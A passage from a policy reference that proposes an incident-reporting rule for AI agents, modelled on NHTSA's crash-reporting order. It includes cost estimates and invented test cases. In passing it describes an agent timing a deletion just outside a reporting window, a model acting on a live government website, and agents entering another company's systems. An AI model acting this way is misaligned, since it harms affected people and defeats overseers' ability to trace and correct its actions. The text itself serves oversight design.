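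This check requires data on incidents beyond the reporting window. NHTSA could not run it on its own spreadsheet, because a crash 35 seconds after a handoff is not reportable and so does not appear there. The causal-link test proposed for agents would include some of these incidents, but a company that was avoiding reports might also fail to trace the link. The regulator should therefore be able to randomly sample harmful incidents from customer complaints and restored backups, whether or not the company reported them, and request the last two minutes of each control record.

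A jump can also have an innocent cause. An approval prompt might expire after 30 seconds and return control to the user, which would put many handoffs just outside the window. Auditors should first look for the same cluster in ordinary work, 30 to 40 seconds before randomly chosen actions that did no harm. If it appears there, a timer is the likely explanation. There is also less reason for suspicion if the pattern existed before the regulator announced the window, or if it occurs in every product that uses the same prompt.

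The jump is more suspicious if it appears only in handovers followed by harm, and only after the rule began. A regulator could learn more by changing the window to 45 seconds. The cluster would stay where it was if a timer caused it, but a company avoiding reports would have a reason to move it. The statistics can justify asking for further evidence, but firm confirmation would have to come from the company's change log, internal messages, or a test in which investigators give the agent a failing task and record when it hands over.

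This behaviour is more practical for an agent than for a car, because an agent can schedule a deletion for 35 seconds after its session ends. It may also do this for good reasons.

### When companies report late or leave things out

NHTSA can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks the order. When it issued the current version in 2025, the legal maximum was about $28,000 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In principle, one report that was 100 days late could cost a company $2.8 million, and 50 such reports would reach the $139 million maximum.

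The agency's best-known enforcement case concerned incomplete crash reports. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and then dragged her, which probably injured her further, according to Teoh and colleagues. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Under a consent order announced in 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision of its reporting.

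The public spreadsheet could not have revealed this omission, because Cruise had filed a report and the crash was counted. The omitted part also concerned what the car did after the first impact, which a form limited to the moments before a crash would not cover. A rule for agents should require the record to continue until the harm stops, because an agent that deletes the wrong files may do further damage while trying to restore them. Auditors also need to compare some narratives with the original logs, since an incomplete narrative can be consistent with every box on the form.

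In a second case, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla in August 2025 after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of being notified of them. NHTSA (2025) noted in its opening summary that many of the reports had arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the timing to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* that the agency wanted to establish the cause and extent of any delays and evaluate Tesla's remedy.

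NHTSA followed this with a formal request for information, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), on 10 October. No outcome appears to have been published by early December 2026, so whether Tesla broke the order is still undecided. The answer may depend largely on where the fault was. If the crash data never reached Tesla, the company may not have had notice and its deadline may not have started, but if the data arrived and nobody processed them, the reports were probably late.

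Outsiders cannot settle this from the spreadsheet, which gives crash and notice dates only by month and year. For AI agent incidents, a regulator could publish the number of days between harm, notice and filing without giving the dates. That would protect customers' privacy, and anyone who sorted the column could still spot a batch of reports filed months late.

The case also suggests that automatic data collection doesn't by itself solve the problem of missing reports. Tesla's cars send far more crash data than Ford's, but Tesla said a fault in collecting that data delayed its reports. Even an agent vendor with excellent logs should test its reporting system regularly, for example by planting a harmless fake incident and timing how long it takes to reach the person who files reports.

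### Evaluators inside AI companies

A regulator with a small staff may want to rely on outside experts who already have access to AI companies. One possible model is an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

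OpenAI described a similar scheme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The scheme covers METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Neither arrangement is an audit of incident reports unless its terms cover them. Employee-like access could let METR's staff at Anthropic read incident files, but it does not oblige them to check whether the company reported every incident. At OpenAI, whether assessors check incident reports depends on the scope agreed with each one. An organisation studying how a model reasons may have no reason to read customer complaints. A reporting rule that relies on embedded evaluators should therefore state that their work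 covers incident files, control records and complaints.

The redaction rights need similar limits. A company has good reasons to redact a customer's name or details of an unfixed security flaw, but it should not be able to redact who had control, when control changed or how many incidents it failed to report. Each redaction should be visibly marked, with a reason given, and the regulator should receive the full text. Delays also need a maximum length, because a company could otherwise postpone an awkward finding until it had replaced the model concerned.

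Evaluators could check for missing reports by sampling support tickets that mention lost or altered data. If they draw 300 of these tickets at random and none describes an incident that the company should have reported but didn't, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such tickets describe one. When a sample contains no cases, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. Finding even a few unreported incidents would justify a larger search.

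Sampling a developer's records can reveal only incidents that somebody reported to the developer. In the database case, the retailer might restore its records, blame the employee and never tell the developer. To estimate how often that happens, a regulator would also need to sample businesses that use agents and look for damage that they never reported to a supplier.

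## A draft reporting rule tested on four cases

The choices made so far fit into ten short clauses. Officials are already working on similar rules. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice copy of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process.

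The rule below is this reference's own construction. Its thresholds are placeholders, which a regulator would have to set from data.

### The draft

1. **Trigger.** An organisation reports an incident if someone suffers an injury or loses more than $1,000, if records leak or disappear for more than an hour, or if an agent enters a system without permission. Each month it also reports totals for a fixed list of near misses, such as restoring a backup after an agent's work, or an agent acting on a live system when its task covered only a test copy.
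2. **Look-back window.** The incident is reportable if an agent acted on the affected system in the 30 seconds before the harm, or if the harm came through anything that an agent had created, changed or sent at any earlier time. If an agent could have changed an item and no record shows who did, the company must assume that the agent did.
3. **Reporting parties.** Model developers, agent builders, deploying organisations and tool providers all have a duty to report. One report is enough, but a company can rely on another's only if it has the report's number. The report names every other party the filer knows of. The regulator sends each of them a copy, and they have ten days to correct it, add to it or state that they have nothing to add. A business with fewer than 50 staff may notify its supplier instead, which then files.
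4. **Filing deadline.** A company has five calendar days to report an injury, an unauthorised entry, a loss above $50,000 or harm to more than 1,000 people's records. Other reports are due on the 15th of the following month. Both periods start when the company receives a credible allegation that an agent contributed. A company that can receive data about its agents' failures must look for them.
5. **Control record.** The software that runs the agent logs every handoff: who held authority before and after, what the receiving party saw, how long it had, what it accepted and which processes were still running. The company keeps the record for three years, and the period restarts if somebody reports an incident.
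6. **Approvals.** A person's approval counts as a contribution only if that person had the relevant information, enough time, the competence to judge and the power to refuse. If one of these was missing, the report names whoever was responsible for the gap.
7. **Delegation.** The organisation that set the original goal answers for the whole task. Every company in the chain passes on the task number and the originator's code, and gives the originator its control record within five days of an incident.
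8. **Updates.** A filer may answer "unknown" in any field. If it later learns something that changes the report, it files an update by the 15th of the following month.
9. **Publication.** The regulator publishes incidents alongside the number of tasks and of actions that changed something, shows who had control at several points before the harm, and states that a report is not a finding of fault.
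10. **Audit.** The regulator samples complaints, support tickets and restored backups, including those that led to no report, and checks them against the control records.

The draft rule's reporting trigger is wider than those in current American laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The draft would require a report within five days, because the agents entered another company's systems. The visa applications would count towards the monthly total of near misses.

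Clause 3 also applies well beyond the leading developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend this far. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. The developer of a downloaded model usually receives no data about how people use it, so the organisation that deployed the agent may hold the only records. Where a supplier does hold logs, a small business can help it find the right ones. For example, Ezell and colleagues point out that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identification number.

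*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list has separate entries for the autonomy that an agent's design allows and the autonomy it exercised at the time. The control record could also separate the two, because they often differ. For example, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so a document describing the agent's permission prompts would give the wrong impression of those sessions.

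Three parts of the draft go further than what NHTSA requires for cars. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, figures for total mileage or independent verification of reports. It objected to the extra burden and said verification would delay the reports. Under the draft, audits take place after a company files its report, which avoids the delay but not the extra burden.

### Four invented cases

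A ticket seller's coding agent writes a 300-line change to the refund system. The approval request appears on the screen of an engineer, Daniel, at 14:02:10, and he approves it at 14:02:14. It is his 58th request that afternoon, and his employer expects him to answer each within a minute. The change goes live at 14:10. At 14:30 the system starts paying some refunds twice, and the company loses $84,000 before anyone notices.

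A hotel chain's agent is moving 40,000 bookings to a new database. It labels the old database "migrated" before it has finished. At 11:00, with 26,000 bookings copied, its password expires, and it returns the task to an employee with the message "Paused: new password needed". The employee asks the IT department for a new password. At 17:00 the hotel's routine clean-up program finds the label and deletes the old database, including the 14,000 bookings that the agent had not copied.

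A furniture maker's purchasing agent sends 120 invoices to an accounting firm's agent to check and pay. One is a forgery with a real supplier's name and a new bank account. The furniture maker's staff knew that criminals were sending such invoices, but the agent's instructions did not mention it. The accounting firm's agent pays the forger $48,200 at 09:40 on 2 March. The furniture maker discovers the loss on 11 March, when the real supplier asks for its money.

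An agent updates a company's mailing list of 3,000 customers. At 09:00, with none of its processes still running, it hands the list to an employee, Priya, and gives her an accurate summary of every change. She spends 50 minutes checking the list and finds no errors. She then emails a newsletter to everyone on the list and attaches the wrong file, which contains the salaries of 212 colleagues.

The table compares the draft with simplified versions of two other rules. Under the last-controller rule, a report is due only if an agent had control at the moment of harm. Under the 30-second rule, an agent's operator reports if the agent acted on the affected system in the 30 seconds before the harm.

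| Case | Last-controller rule | 30-second rule | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller's refunds | No report; names Daniel | No report | The ticket seller reports within five days. Contributions: the agent's faulty code and the employer's one-minute target |
| Hotel chain's bookings | No report; names the employee | No report | The hotel chain reports within five days. Contributions: the agent's early label and incomplete message, and a clean-up program that did not check the copy |
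| Furniture maker's invoice | The accounting firm reports; names its agent | The accounting firm reports; records its agent's payment | The furniture maker reports by 15 April. Contributions: the missing warning, the accounting agent's failure to query the new bank account, and the forger |
| Priya's newsletter | No report; names Priya | No report | Priya's employer reports by the 15th of the next month. Contribution: Priya's choice of attachment, and nothing by the agent |

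**Daniel's approval** fails the test in clause 6 because he did not have enough time. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports review speeds at one software organisation. Colleagues who inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the defects. Programmers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14%, though part of that gap may be because it is hard to see one's own mistakes. At the slower speed, 300 lines take about 90 minutes. To read them in the four seconds he took, Daniel would have needed a speed of 270,000 lines an hour, and even the full minute his employer allowed would have required 18,000. If his employer had given him two hours and he had still answered in four seconds, the report would name his approval too.

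Quick approvals are common. In the sample examined in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of accepted agent-written changes were merged within six minutes of creation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that an average project accepted 34.5% of agents' changes without any human review, and nearly as large a share of people's changes (30.5%).

A control record can show that Daniel approved the change too quickly to have read it, but it can't show that a colleague who took longer did read it. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of agent-built changes at a financial technology start-up, the researchers had to ask the two engineers whether they read every changed line. If a company responded to clause 6 by disabling its approval button for 90 minutes, its records would look better whether or not anyone read more.

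The hotel employee is not blamed, because the agent's message gave no hint that anything would be deleted. If the message had warned that the clean-up program would run at 17:00, the employee would have had six hours to remove the label, which is ample time, and the report would name the employee as well. If the hotel had restored the bookings within an hour, the event would appear only in the hotel's monthly total of near misses.

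All three rules require a report on the false invoice because an agent made the payment. Under the two simpler rules, the accounting firm files the report, but it has no way of knowing that the furniture maker left out a warning. The firm might also dispute whose authority its agent was using. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity behind each use of a tool. That record would show whether the agent paid from the furniture maker's account as its representative or under the accounting firm's own permissions.

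Priya's mistake is reportable only because the salaries went out through a list that the agent had changed. The report would list the agent as involved but not as contributing. Her employer can support this with the control record, which shows an accurate summary, no running processes and 50 minutes of undisturbed control. Even if the record were missing, the assumption in clause 2 would establish only that a report was due, not that the agent had contributed.

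The draft is worse than the last-controller rule here. Both lead to the same conclusion about Priya, but the last-controller rule requires no paperwork, while the draft produces a report from which a regulator learns almost nothing about agents.

### What the draft would cost one company

Suppose a company's 1,000 employees give agents a million tasks a year. The company has 400 incidents a year, from all causes, that are serious enough to meet the trigger. Agents are involved in 80 of them, including 30 like Priya's in which the agent did nothing wrong. Of the 80, 20 also involve another company.

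These figures are guesses, because nobody has published a rate of harmful incidents for agents in ordinary use. The nearest figures come from an Anthropic study of Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Anthropic's automated check. Because the study covered only flagged sessions, these percentages would greatly overstate the risk in an ordinary session.

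The estimate uses NHTSA's figure of two hours per report, which includes one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. It also uses the agency's 9% update rate for driver-assistance reports. The other times are assumptions.

| Work | Clause | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each harmful incident to see whether an agent had a hand in it | 2 | 400 × 3 hours | 1,200 |
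| Filing reports | 3 and 4 | 80 × 2 hours | 160 |
| Collecting other companies' control records | 7 | 20 × 4 hours | 80 |
| Answering audit requests | 10 | 20 × 3 hours | 60 |
| Monthly totals of near misses | 1 | 12 × 4 hours | 48 |
| Updates | 8 | 7 × 2 hours | 14 |
| **Total** | | | **1,562** |

At NHTSA's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, the total comes to about $197,000, or 20 cents a task. This excludes the cost of building the software that keeps the control record.

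The look-back clause accounts for 77% of the hours, most of them spent on the 320 incidents that involved no agent. With only a 30-second window, checking the time-stamps would take perhaps ten minutes per incident, or 67 hours a year, but the rule would miss both the refunds and the hotel bookings.

Better records would reduce the time spent on tracing without narrowing the rule. If the company's software marked every file, permission and record that an agent changed, tracing might take half an hour instead of three hours. The total would then fall to 562 hours. Raising the $1,000 threshold would also save time, since the company would have fewer incidents to trace.

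Early estimates of this kind tend to be unreliable. When NHTSA introduced its crash-reporting order in 2021, it expected companies to spend 12,539 hours a year on it. After five months of real reports, NHTSA raised the figure to 31,319, partly because it had changed the deadlines. If the estimate here is too low by the same factor, about 2.5, the actual figure would be about 3,900 hours.

The regulator would need more staff as well. A thousand companies like this one would file 80,000 reports a year, over eight times the 9,574 that NHTSA expects under its order. Even at 15 minutes each, the time NHTSA allows for a simple crash report, reading them would take 20,000 hours.

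### Two ways the draft could fail

A company could hide an agent's work under a person's name. Suppose an employee copies a script from the agent's window into a new file. The file's history shows a human author, so the tracing stops there. The assumption in clause 2 doesn't apply, because a record shows who made the change. Employees already do this out of habit, and a company that wanted fewer reports could make it a policy. *Who Approved This?* asked engineers whether they know when an agent prepared a change that arrives from a colleague's account.

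To close this gap, clause 5 would have to require the agent's software to keep fingerprints of what it writes, and clause 2 would have to require the company to compare any harmful file with those fingerprints before ruling out a link. The software would have to fingerprint short passages separately, because a single hash of the whole script would stop matching after any edit. Even then, the comparison would miss a thoroughly rewritten script.

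The rule should also protect employees who admit that an agent did the work. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the European Union's aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory, shield the person who reports from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed.

The draft could also expose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might target a company that must report incidents just to get such information into the report. Clause 3 makes this easier because the regulator sends a copy to every party the filer names. A dishonest tool provider could cause a customer a $1,500 loss, then learn from its copy of the report which other tools and instructions the customer's agent uses.

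The regulator should therefore send each party only the task number, the times of the handoffs and any allegations about that party's conduct. Investigators would keep the rest. Each party could still answer allegations against it but would be less able to spot errors elsewhere in the report, such as a false claim that another supplier's agent had finished its work.
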